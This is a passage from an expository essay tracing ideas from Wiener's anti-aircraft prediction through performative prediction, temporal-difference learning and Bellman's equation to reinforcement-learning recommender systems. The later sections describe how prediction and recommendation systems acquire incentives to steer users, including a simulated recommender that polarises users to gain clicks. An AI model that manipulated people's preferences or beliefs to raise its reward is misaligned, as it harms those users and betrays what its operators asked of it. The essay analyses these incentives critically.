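None of the people in these studies had any reason to defeat the forecast. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book on cybernetics, Wiener used two devils to explain what changes when someone does. His Augustinian devil stands for nature, or the disorder in it. A scientist may need years to discover its rules, but it will not change them to thwart the scientist. His Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win and will bluff and change tactics to do it.

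Wiener's predictor was suited to what he called the Augustinian devil, an opponent that does not change its behaviour to defeat you. It assumed that the statistics of an aircraft's flight stay the same over time. Rough air moves an aircraft about regardless of what the gunners have learned, but a pilot who knows they are aiming along his present course has a reason to change it. Division 7 recognised this when it warned that good shooting would put an end to straight flight.

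Two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines to play against the second kind of opponent. David Hagelbarger's machine, described in his paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), played matching pennies. The player chooses left or right, and the machine tries to guess which. The machine wins the point if it guesses correctly, and the player wins it otherwise. Hagelbarger thought that a machine able to adjust itself might be valuable to the telephone industry, which served large numbers of people with changing needs and desires.

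Claude Shannon, who had rederived Wiener's theory of prediction with Bode, then built a simpler version. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice in between. It recorded what the player did in each situation and, if he had been consistent, predicted that he would do it again. In a 1953 memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon remarked that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method than to von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at a similar game by judging how clever his opponent is. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) recreated both machines in software, and Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's.

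Von Neumann's method is to choose at random. Suppose the player picks left with probability p, and the machine guesses left with probability q. The machine wins with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the player chooses left with probability one half, the machine wins half the time however it guesses. If that probability is 0.6, the machine can always guess left and win 60% of the time. Each choice must also be independent of everything that came before. Someone who switches sides after 60% of rounds will use left and right about equally, but a machine that always bets on a switch will beat him 60% of the time. Satat notes in *Mind Reader* that people find sequences of independent choices extremely hard to produce.

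A player can easily make random choices by flipping a coin. A machine guessing which of two options he will pick can then be right only 50% of the time in the long run, however long his record and however good the algorithm. He can't be beaten in the long run, but he can't expect to win either, because he has given up any chance of exploiting patterns in the machine's guesses. How predictable people are therefore depends partly on what they gain by hiding their habits, and a record from before they had a reason to hide them can badly overstate it.

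### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to defeat it. If a traffic service predicts a jam, some drivers take another road and the jam is smaller. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their theory also covers people who deliberately change their details to get a better credit score.

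The usual response is retraining, which means collecting new data after people have reacted, fitting the model again and putting it back to work. To see what happens, suppose that the outcome averages

10 + e × forecast

where e is the strength of the reaction. With squared error, the best forecast for a batch of data is its average, so each new forecast is 10 plus e times the old one. Starting from a forecast of 10 gives

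| Round of retraining | e = −0.5 | e = 0.8 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 18 | −2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 29.5 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 33.6 | 15.9 |
| In the end | 6.67 | 50 | Never settles |

Retraining stops changing the forecast when the forecast equals 10 + e × forecast, which puts the balance point at 10/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by e. With e = −0.5, the distance halves and changes sign, so the forecast approaches 6.67 from alternating sides. With e = 0.8, the distance shrinks by a fifth each round, and the forecast rises slowly towards 50. With e = −1.2, the balance point is 4.55, but each correction overshoots it by more than the last, like Wiener's badly designed thermostat. In practice the swings would stop growing at some point, because the number of cars on a road can't fall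 below zero.

The accuracy in the middle column deserves some suspicion, because the forecast of 50 itself raised the average outcome by 40. Without any forecast, the outcome would have averaged 10. The forecast is still perfectly accurate on average, and a company could honestly report that it had stood up to repeated testing.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if

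ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the training error rises on either side of its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. In the example γ and β are equal, so e has to lie between −1 and 1. They also showed that retraining can fail to settle beyond the limit. An abrupt reaction can also keep retraining from settling. If every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is one half or more, and every driver takes it otherwise, retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

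Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes conditions under which retraining still converges when several forecasters retrain simultaneously, when people influence one another through networks, or when people lose trust in a forecaster that predicts badly.

The 2020 theorem gives no guarantee when people react strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found a way to deal with that case, using the same algebra as the example. Suppose that the outcome has some part that does not depend on the forecast, like the 10 above. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large forecasts, so that each round gives

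new forecast = (10 + e × old forecast) / (1 + δ)

This settles whenever e is smaller in size than 1 + δ. With e = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 3.7, but it is inaccurate because the outcome then averages 5.6. Hardt shows that the forecaster can do better by measuring the reaction. In the last column of the table, the forecast first falls by 12 and then rises by 14.4. Dividing the second change by the first gives e = −1.2, and 10/(1 + 1.2) then gives the balance point of 4.55 directly.

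This works only if e and the 10 stay the same from one round to the next. Hardt also considers reactions that vary from item to item, and these can make the forecasts rank items in the wrong order. For example, one video might average 10 minutes of viewing without a forecast and have e = 0.8, while another might average 20 and have e = 0.5. Plain retraining settles at 50 for the first and 40 for the second, so the video that people would watch less without a forecast gets the higher one.

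In all these cases the forecaster takes each batch of data as given, and moves people only as a side effect. It could instead choose the forecast that will have the smallest error after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that this can lead to a different answer. In a version with numbers, suppose that a person says yes with probability

0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

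Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right and has a mean-square error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, so it is wrong by about six points, but its mean-square error is lower, at 0.1833. People who say yes 77% of the time vary less than people who say yes 75% of the time, and this reduction in variation outweighs the error added by the exaggerated forecast. A system trained to minimise this kind of error has an influence incentive, meaning that it scores better by changing the person, even though its designers asked only for accurate predictions.

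## Which ideas in reinforcement learning came from fire control?

A forecaster that exaggerates to lower its error steers people as a by-product, whereas a reinforcement learning system chooses its actions for their effects, so steering is its purpose. Some recent works link machine learning in general to the war. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, go from wartime gun directors and Wiener's predictor to cybernetics, and then to neural networks. (They call Wiener's project an anti-aircraft missile system, though he designed it for guns.) Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, write that the field has seen "a revival of his ideas" about feedback, and give performative prediction as a prominent example. Ideas can be revived in this sense just by resembling earlier ones, so to show descent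 we need a method that somebody took from fire control and passed on. Least-squares prediction is the one good candidate.

### From Wiener's equations to a rule that learns

Wiener needed autocorrelations from complete flight records before he could solve for his weights. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, found a way to set the weights without them. Their 1960 paper, *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, starts with a predictor that forecasts the next value of a signal from a weighted sum of its present and past values, the same form as Wiener's ten-weight rule. Widrow and Hoff derive the mean-square error and note that the best weights are those at which its slope is zero. They call this "the discrete analogue" of Wiener's method and list his book on prediction in their references, so his influence on their work is documented.

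Their own contribution was to replace the equations with a small correction after every example:

change in w = α × (z − w·x) × x

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, w·x is the forecast, z is the actual outcome, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

For the pilot who wanders from side to side of his line, the best weight for a forecast two seconds ahead is about 0.90. If the learner starts with a weight of 0.5 and the plane is 100 yards to the right, the forecast is 50 yards. Two seconds later, the plane is actually at 80 yards. With distances in hundreds of yards and α = 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.03, to 0.53. Further examples push it up or down, and on average it stops drifting only when the error is uncorrelated with the input. Wiener's equations follow from the same condition, which here puts the weight near 0.90. The weight never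 quite settles, because each new example still moves it a little. A smaller α makes the weight steadier but slows learning.

Widrow and Hoff built Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail, to demonstrate the rule. It had 16 toggle switches in a square, each set to +1 or −1, and 17 adjustable weights, one of them for a constant. An operator set up a pattern, read the error from a meter, and changed every weight by a seventeenth of the error in whichever direction reduced it. If the output was 34 units too low, each weight moved by 2, and the error for that pattern became zero. Adaline learned to tell the letters T, G and F apart using mathematics from the work on aircraft, but it used nothing from that work about pilots.

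They also estimated how much accuracy a machine loses by learning from few examples, a problem Wiener could not overcome with only two flights to learn from. They estimated that a machine with ten weights that learns from ten examples will make about twice as many mistakes as the best possible setting of the same weights. In their test, the best setting got 12 out of 100 noisy patterns wrong. Four machines that had each learned from ten patterns got 25, 19, 20 and 28 wrong, on average 92% more than the best setting. The estimate assumes that the errors are not strongly correlated, so it would have been too optimistic for successive seconds of a single flight.

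### Learning from the next forecast

The Widrow-Hoff rule needs to know the outcome before it can correct anything. Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a weatherman who forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives rain a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. The Widrow-Hoff rule waits until Saturday and then moves the forecast for days like Monday towards what happened. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves it towards Tuesday's forecast, and can do so on Tuesday. If α is 0.1 and each kind of day has its own adjustable forecast, the results are:

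| Rule | Monday's forecast moves towards | If Saturday is wet | If Saturday is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widrow-Hoff | Saturday's weather | 55% | 45% |
| Simplest TD rule | Tuesday's forecast | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Sutton's general rule, for forecasts that are weighted sums of the inputs, is

change in w at step t = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (xₜ + λxₜ₋₁ + λ²xₜ₋₂ + …)

where Pₜ is the forecast at step t and the last forecast is followed by the outcome itself. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of each change goes back to earlier forecasts. At λ = 0 only the latest forecast moves, as in the table.

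At λ = 1, all the earlier forecasts move equally, and the total change over the week is the same as under the Widrow-Hoff rule. The totals match because the changes from each forecast to the next, and from the last forecast to the outcome, add up to the gap between the first forecast and the outcome. If the forecasts are 50, 75 and 60, and then it rains, which counts as 100, the changes are +25, −15 and +40. They add up to 50, the gap between Monday's forecast and the outcome. Sutton proved that the two rules agree for any sequence, so TD learning contains the Widrow-Hoff rule as a special case.

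Sutton used a board game to show how learning from a later prediction can be more useful than learning from the actual outcome. A player reaches a position he has never seen before, then a familiar one that leads to a loss nine times out of ten, but this time he gets lucky and wins. The Widrow-Hoff rule credits the new position with a win. A TD rule rates it as bad because it led to a bad position, which is more useful. Sutton also tested the rules on a random walk across five squares with an exit at each end, using them to estimate the chance of leaving on the right. He used 100 sets of ten walks and showed each set to the learner repeatedly until the weights stopped changing. Of the seven values of λ he tried, 0 gave the best estimates and 1, the Widrow-Hoff rule, gave the worst. The Widrow-Hoff rule had the smallest error on the ten walks used for training, but that did not guarantee good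 estimates for later walks. Wiener had found the same problem when he moved from course 303 to course 304.

TD learning can also mislead. If a familiar position usually loses but always wins when the player reaches it from a new one, a TD rule undervalues the new position because it bases its estimate on the position that follows. The error arises because the description of the familiar position omits how the player got there, which affects the outcome.

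Widrow and Hoff's influence on Sutton is documented, since he starts from their rule and works from it to his own. But he doesn't cite Wiener, and he credits the idea of learning from successive forecasts to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Samuel's program adjusted its score for each board position to be closer to the score it calculated by looking several moves ahead. Andrew Barto, who supervised Sutton's doctorate, recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the connection to Samuel "was not fully appreciated at first." Fire control's contribution to TD learning, which came by way of Stanford, was the practice of correcting weights in proportion to an error.

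Even that part had a second source, in the psychology of animal learning. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, an Air Force report (Barto and Sutton, 1981), analyses a "Rescorla-Wagner/Widrow-Hoff predictor." The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had published a rule of the same form as the Widrow-Hoff rule in 1972 to describe how an animal comes to expect food after a signal. A student of animal learning could therefore have brought the rule into reinforcement learning without help from the engineers.

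### Learning from a score

These rules can predict something like the weather, but they don't act to change it. They also need the right answer, which either comes from a person or becomes known later. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score for what it did. Barto compares this to a film critic, who can give a film two stars without any idea of what the director should have done instead. Adaline's operator could see that the output was 34 units too low, but a reinforcement learner might receive only a score of 3. That score doesn't show whether 3 is good or what would have earned more, so the learner has to try other actions and compare their scores.

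Trial-and-error learning comes from animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948, and a few researchers built or simulated such learners in the early 1950s. Barto found that most of the field then moved away from trial and error without noticing, because researchers mistook error correction for it. In one of his examples, Widrow and Hoff described their machine as a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", although the boss in their scheme follows the slope of a known error.

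Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, brought trial and error back. His *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972) argued against the view that living things aim above all at homeostasis, a steady state in which temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within safe limits. Ross Ashby had concluded that this was the goal of "a great deal, if not all" of normal adult behaviour. Klopf replied, "Animals are not homeostats, they are heterostats." A heterostat is a system that tries to maximize some quantity, and he thought that for animals this quantity was pleasure minus pain. In his view, an animal looks after its temperature and blood sugar because it can't get much pleasure otherwise.

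Klopf argued by analogy that neurons are hedonists. He reasoned that nervous systems resemble societies, so a neuron resembles a person, and people, according to Aristotle, seek happiness. He admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, and he relied more on experiments in physiology and psychology. He also proposed a mechanism in which a neuron waits a few hundred milliseconds or more after firing. If further excitation arrives, the neuron strengthens the connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time, and becomes less likely to fire in the same circumstances.

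Klopf worked in the opposite direction to Galison's story, starting with a very old view of human beings and applying it to a component he hoped engineers would build.

His break with the cybernetic goal-seeker is real, but easy to overstate. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has nothing left to do once the room reaches that temperature, while a maximiser has no such resting point unless it can detect that it has reached the maximum. But the thermostat can be made a maximiser if its reward is minus the squared distance from 20 degrees. The best possible reward is then zero, and the same behaviour satisfies both descriptions. The more important difference is in the information available to the system. Barto and Sutton distinguished searches in which you can recognise the target when you find it from searches in which you can't. The torpedo of the 1943 paper carries out the first kind of search,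 and a reinforcement learner usually carries out the second.

In the late 1970s the Air Force paid the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. The three professors in charge had founded a Cybernetics Center there, and they hired Barto as a researcher. Sutton, who had corresponded with Klopf as an undergraduate, joined as a graduate student. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto recall realising in 1979 that hardly anyone had used computers to explore one of the simplest of Klopf's ideas, "a learning system that wants something." They call their whole account of reinforcement learning an outcome of that project, and they dedicated the book to Klopf. Cybernetics therefore had a documented influence on reinforcement learning, but it influenced Klopf largely as a view to argue against.

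### Bellman's equation

Klopf's neuron looks only a few seconds ahead. Many decisions pay off much later, and the mathematics for those came from Richard Bellman, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s on problems of planning in stages. His method, dynamic programming, relies on the fact that the best plan consists of a first step followed by the best plan from wherever that step leads. If v(s) is the most reward one can expect from state s onwards, then

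v(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of: expected reward now + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a factory manager can run a worn machine for another week or stop to repair it. Running it earns 10 now, and next week the machine is equally likely to be in a state worth 80 or one worth 20. Repairing it earns nothing now but guarantees the state worth 80 next week. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, running is worth 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 and repairing is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so she should repair the machine.

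Bellman's method needs the probabilities in advance. TD learning can manage without them by replacing the expected future with the one that actually follows:

error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the present state

If the learner estimates the worn machine's value at 60, repairs it and reaches a state with an estimated value of 80, the error is 0 + 72 − 60 = 12. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 61.2. The correction still has the Widrow-Hoff form, but Bellman's right-hand side replaces the true answer. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used this kind of error to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Their program had a critic, which learned to predict the penalty for letting the pole fall, and an actor, which learned which way to push the cart by using changes in the critic's prediction as its score.

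Bellman's influence is also well documented, though it came late. Several years after the pole-balancing program, Barto, Sutton and Watkins used dynamic programming to explain a learner much like the critic in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. Sutton and Barto thank Watkins and three others for helping them see the value of the connection. By 1991 Sutton and colleagues were presenting reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct approach to "adaptive optimal control." Reinforcement learning therefore belongs to control theory, but mostly to a postwar branch that owes little to Wiener's predictor.

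### Who paid

The armed forces supported nearly every step. RAND worked mainly for the Air Force in Bellman's time. The Army Signal Corps, the Navy and the Air Force jointly funded Widrow and Hoff, and the Air Force supported Klopf's 1972 study. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Air Force's Avionics Laboratory paid for the Massachusetts project from September 1977 to August 1980, and Klopf was the Air Force's project engineer. Anderson's 1986 dissertation lists three successive contracts from the same two bodies, and Sutton's 1988 paper acknowledges the last of them. The National Science Foundation and the telephone company GTE also supported the work that led to the textbook.

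Military money helped fund early reinforcement learning research, but that is poor evidence that the field inherited the wartime picture of the pilot. The final report of the Massachusetts project lists the project's aims as image understanding, speech recognition and decision making. Its examples come from animal conditioning and from simple simulated creatures finding their way around, and its arguments are with psychologists and computer scientists about how learning works.

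### Other people as probabilities

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a robot's environment can include its own motors. Barto and Sutton had written in 1981 that the line between agent and environment can be drawn anywhere, and that moving it only changes the problem the system faces.

Wherever the line goes, other people are normally on the far side of it. Consider a tutoring program that can give a pupil a hint or let her struggle. If she is stuck, she solves the problem 70% of the time with a hint and 30% without. In the model, she is these two numbers:

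p(solved | stuck, hint) = 0.7

p(solved | stuck, no hint) = 0.3

A pupil who succeeds seven times in ten with a hint and three times in ten without one would have the same description as a faulty lock that opens at those rates with and without someone jiggling the key. Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't store these probabilities. They store only how much reward each action tends to bring, so they represent the pupil only through the value of giving a hint.

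The probabilities p(s′ | s, a) treat the pupil as a black box, much as Wiener's formula treated the pilot, with no account of an inner life. But they also depend on the program's action, a, whereas Wiener's formula had no term for anything the gunners did. A table of these probabilities can therefore be used to predict what a person will do and to find what would make her do something else. If the program's reward is the number of problems solved, the pupil is its plant in the strict sense, meaning the system it controls. The action term, which makes this control possible, came from elsewhere.

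### What would make the other side an agent?

The textbook model assumes an agent and describes how it should act. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) start from a system's behaviour and ask whether it comes from an agent. They consider whether the system is better explained as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs or as an agent that acts to achieve a goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation from the observed behaviour.

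For example, suppose something on a grid takes five steps to the right and reaches food. A device that moves at random in four directions would do this with probability 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. An agent that wants the food and steps towards it 90% of the time would do it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, which makes the path about 600 times more likely than under the random device. But a device that always moves right would take this path with certainty, so it explains the path even better than the agent does. An observer can distinguish this device from the agent by moving the food to the left, as with the torpedo and the falling brick. The conclusion depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely they seemed beforehand, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling their definition relative.

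*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses a causal test instead. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody rewires a heating system so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts a cooler. A simple thermostat keeps sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. The human operators pass easily, because they adapted when experimenters reversed the direction of an error. A fixed description of a person as a machine part leaves out this ability to adapt.

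It also spoils the tutoring program's table. If the pupil notices that sitting still brings a hint, she may start sitting still before trying anything. The program's 0.7, which it learned from pupils who were stuck, then no longer applies to her. Adding what she has learned to the state could in principle repair the model, but the program can't observe that directly.

Whether the thermostat fails to adapt depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat together with an engineer who would notice the cold and change the wiring does adapt. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is the source of its actions, has a goal, or adapts depends on where we draw its boundary and what we count as a goal or an adaptation. This is a good argument against looking for one correct list of agents, but some choices are still more useful than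 others. Treating a pupil as a pair of probabilities may be good enough for planning a week of lessons, but it will fail once she starts to exploit the system.

A second paper by Abel and colleagues (2025), *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measures influence in both directions. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes, and plasticity is how much its observations influence what it does. On this account, the tutoring program's influence over the pupil is the same quantity as the pupil's openness to influence by the program. Abel and colleagues also show that an agent cannot maximize both empowerment and plasticity at once. The measure does not capture whether the influence is good for anyone, so a pupil who learns a great deal from a tutor and one who merely obeys it could both score high on plasticity.

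### When the environment is also learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once. For example, two delivery robots might keep meeting in a narrow corridor. The first learns that when it pushes ahead, the second gives way 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for getting through and −2 for a collision, pushing ahead has an average reward of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. But the second robot is learning too, and after a while it gives way only 30% of the time. The average reward for pushing ahead is then 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. The first robot's transition probabilities are out of date, even though the corridor is the same, because they depended on the second robot's behavior.

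The usual remedy is a Markov game, which Michael Littman proposed as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. The probabilities become p(s′ | s, a, b), where b is the other robot's action. The probabilities of what happens when both robots push ahead don't change as either one learns. The uncertainty is now about b, and predicting b requires working out what the other robot gains and what it expects the first one to do. There may also no longer be a single best action, as in matching pennies.

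Instead of using this remedy, designers can let each robot treat the others as part of its environment, which is simpler and sometimes works. Including a second chooser in the model also doesn't determine how the robot should treat that chooser, since a robot that knows what the other one wants can use the knowledge to make way for it or to block it more effectively. Barto and Sutton anticipated some of this in 1981. They expected networks of Klopf's pleasure-seeking components to behave like players in a game, and they listed the subjects that a theory of such networks would have to cover, among them cooperation, coalitions "and even trust and threat."

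## When does a recommender system stop predicting people and start steering them?

A recommender system chooses which films, videos or posts to show each user. Like the tutoring program, it can be used to predict people or to change them. The field's most famous contest tested only prediction.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,000 customers on 17,770 films. Netflix kept other ratings by the same customers secret, and teams had to predict them. Most customers had rated few of the films. The released ratings covered about 1.2% of the 8.5 billion possible pairs of customer and film, though Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) give the figure as 0.1% in *Top-K Off-Policy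 Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*.

Netflix scored entries by the square root of their mean squared error, which gives the error in stars. Its own software scored 0.9525. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 in 2009, so three years of competition reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

Squared error had much the same fault here that Wiener had found in it. A customer sees only the films at the top of her list, so she loses nothing if the software predicts 2.5 stars instead of 1.5 for a film it will never show her. Squared error penalized that mistake as much as an equally large one that changed what she saw.

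Much of the progress came from matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers and predicts

rating = baseline + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + …

Here the u's describe the customer and the f's describe the film, while the baseline accounts for customers who rate generously and films that are popular. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean, but one of them may turn out to separate action films from quiet dramas.

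Suppose the baseline is 3.6, the customer's numbers are 1.2 and −0.5, and the film's are 0.8 and 0.4. The prediction is 3.6 + 0.96 − 0.20 = 4.36. If she gives the film five stars, the error is 0.64. A method that Simon Funk, a programmer competing under a pseudonym, published on his blog in 2006 then corrects both lists:

change in u = α × error × f

change in f = α × error × u

With α = 0.1, her first number rises from 1.20 to 1.25 and the film's from 0.80 to 0.88. After the second numbers are also corrected, the prediction is 4.52. (Funk also pulled the numbers slightly towards zero to limit overfitting.) Each correction has the Widrow-Hoff form, with the film's numbers as the input for correcting the customer's, and vice versa.

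The mathematics is therefore close to Widrow and Hoff's, which drew on Wiener's. But no letter, citation or person seems to tie the prize's organisers or winners to fire control. Squared error was also a standard measure long before Wiener, since Legendre published least squares in 1805.

Teams in the contest could predict the customers' hidden ratings but not influence them, because the customers had already given those ratings.

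### From ratings to retention

Netflix never used the complete winning entry from the Netflix Prize. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work, and that the company had moved into streaming. A streaming company can see what people watch and when they stop, so it has less need to ask them for star ratings.

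The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of recommender systems. In *Captivating Algorithms* (2019), he describes a shift from prediction error to what he calls "captivation metrics", which measure whether users keep coming back. Developers often told him they aimed to hook people. Seaver compares their systems to animal traps, drawing on the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea that a trap contains a model of the animal it is meant to catch. A hunter who digs a pit on a deer path is predicting where deer will walk in order to catch one.

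This is good evidence of what the developers were trying to do, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. A service can also keep its users by being useful to them.

### Clicks as reward

A recommender designed to retain users may still consider each recommendation separately. Eugene Ie, Vihan Jain and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, wrote that most practical recommenders estimate immediate engagement without considering how recommendations affect people's later behaviour. Reinforcement learning allows a system to take those later effects into account.

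Chen and colleagues describe a reinforcement learner used at YouTube. Its action is to recommend one of millions of videos. Its state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the user's history and updates with each new video. The network ignores recommendations that earned no reward, on the assumption that the user probably didn't notice them. The reward reflects "different user activities" and is zero if the user doesn't click. Training makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the total reward that follows it over the next 4 to 10 hours.

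The system learns from logs of what earlier versions recommended, which creates a bias. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, ten videos are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst ones most often. Out of every 55 recommendations, it showed the 1-point video ten times, the 2-point video nine times, and so on down to the 10-point video once. A learner that only reinforces whatever earned points ends up choosing each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best video then gets 4.5% of recommendations, the same as the worst.

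To correct this, Chen and colleagues multiply each reward by the new system's probability of choosing that video, divided by the old system's. If the old system showed a video one time in 100 and the new one would show it one time in 20, the video's reward is multiplied by five. With this correction, the learner settles on the best video.

In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations for videos other than those the old system recommended most. It had no significant effect on total viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, to account for users seeing a whole page of videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% increase as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but the number of videos someone watches is weak evidence of enjoyment, and the correction that raised viewing time reduced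 that number by 0.16%.

These tests can't show what planning ahead does to users, because the old and new systems in each comparison had the same reward. On YouTube, Ie and colleagues compared a system that factored in users' later behaviour with one that used only their immediate response. They reported more engagement from the first, but this result, too, is about engagement rather than users' tastes.

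Because the period is 4 to 10 hours, a video that makes someone watch more that evening gets credit for it, while a video that slowly changes her interests over a month gets almost none for the later part of the change. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by applying the correction across several steps, multiplying the ratios together. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of three recommendations, that sequence counts eight times.

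### The influence incentive

Suppose a woman clicks on 40% of the gardening videos a system shows her. She clicks on 30% of the true-crime videos at first, but on 60% after she has seen three. Ten gardening recommendations bring an average of 4 clicks, while ten true-crime recommendations bring 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.1. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click will recommend gardening, but one that maximizes total clicks over ten recommendations will recommend true crime.

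The second system has an incentive to influence the woman, who has become its plant, the control theory term for the system being controlled. We can't tell from the clicks whether she has discovered something she would always have liked or has developed, through repetition, a taste she would rather not have.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the way for a system to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argued that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the system learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

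Russell conflates how predictable users are with how likely they are to click. A user who clicks on one recommendation in ten is easy to predict, since a guess of "no click" is right 90% of the time. For a user who clicks on three in four, the best guess is right only 75% of the time, yet she is worth far more to the company. A system rewarded for clicks therefore gains from users who reliably click on something, not from predictability itself. Predictability of any kind does benefit a system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, as the theory of performative prediction also shows.

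*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. Its author expected any gain from making people more predictable to be tiny compared with random variation and with the gain from showing them what they already like. A commenter replied that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. That method can create an incentive to make users more predictable, but the commenter conceded that a short-sighted method might have worked just as well.

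### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, diagram the incentive with arrows from causes to effects. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs both the recorded state and a hidden variable for what each user thinks.

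Two kinds of path then lead from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want a recommender system to earn reward by matching users' existing opinions. If it can also earn reward by changing those opinions, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. By this definition, a system that changes people by accident isn't steering them, however large the change, because its recommendations would have been the same anyway. The definition is hard to apply to a real platform, since nobody can train a system on users whose opinions are unaffected by recommendations.

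Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a system would learn to tamper. Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the system showed left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

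Tampering with a user can increase total clicks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each opposing article raises the user's chance of clicking on an article from their own side by a tenth of its current value. Seven right-wing articles would then raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to the limit of 75%. Those seven would bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but the remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. Showing left-wing articles from the start would bring 12.

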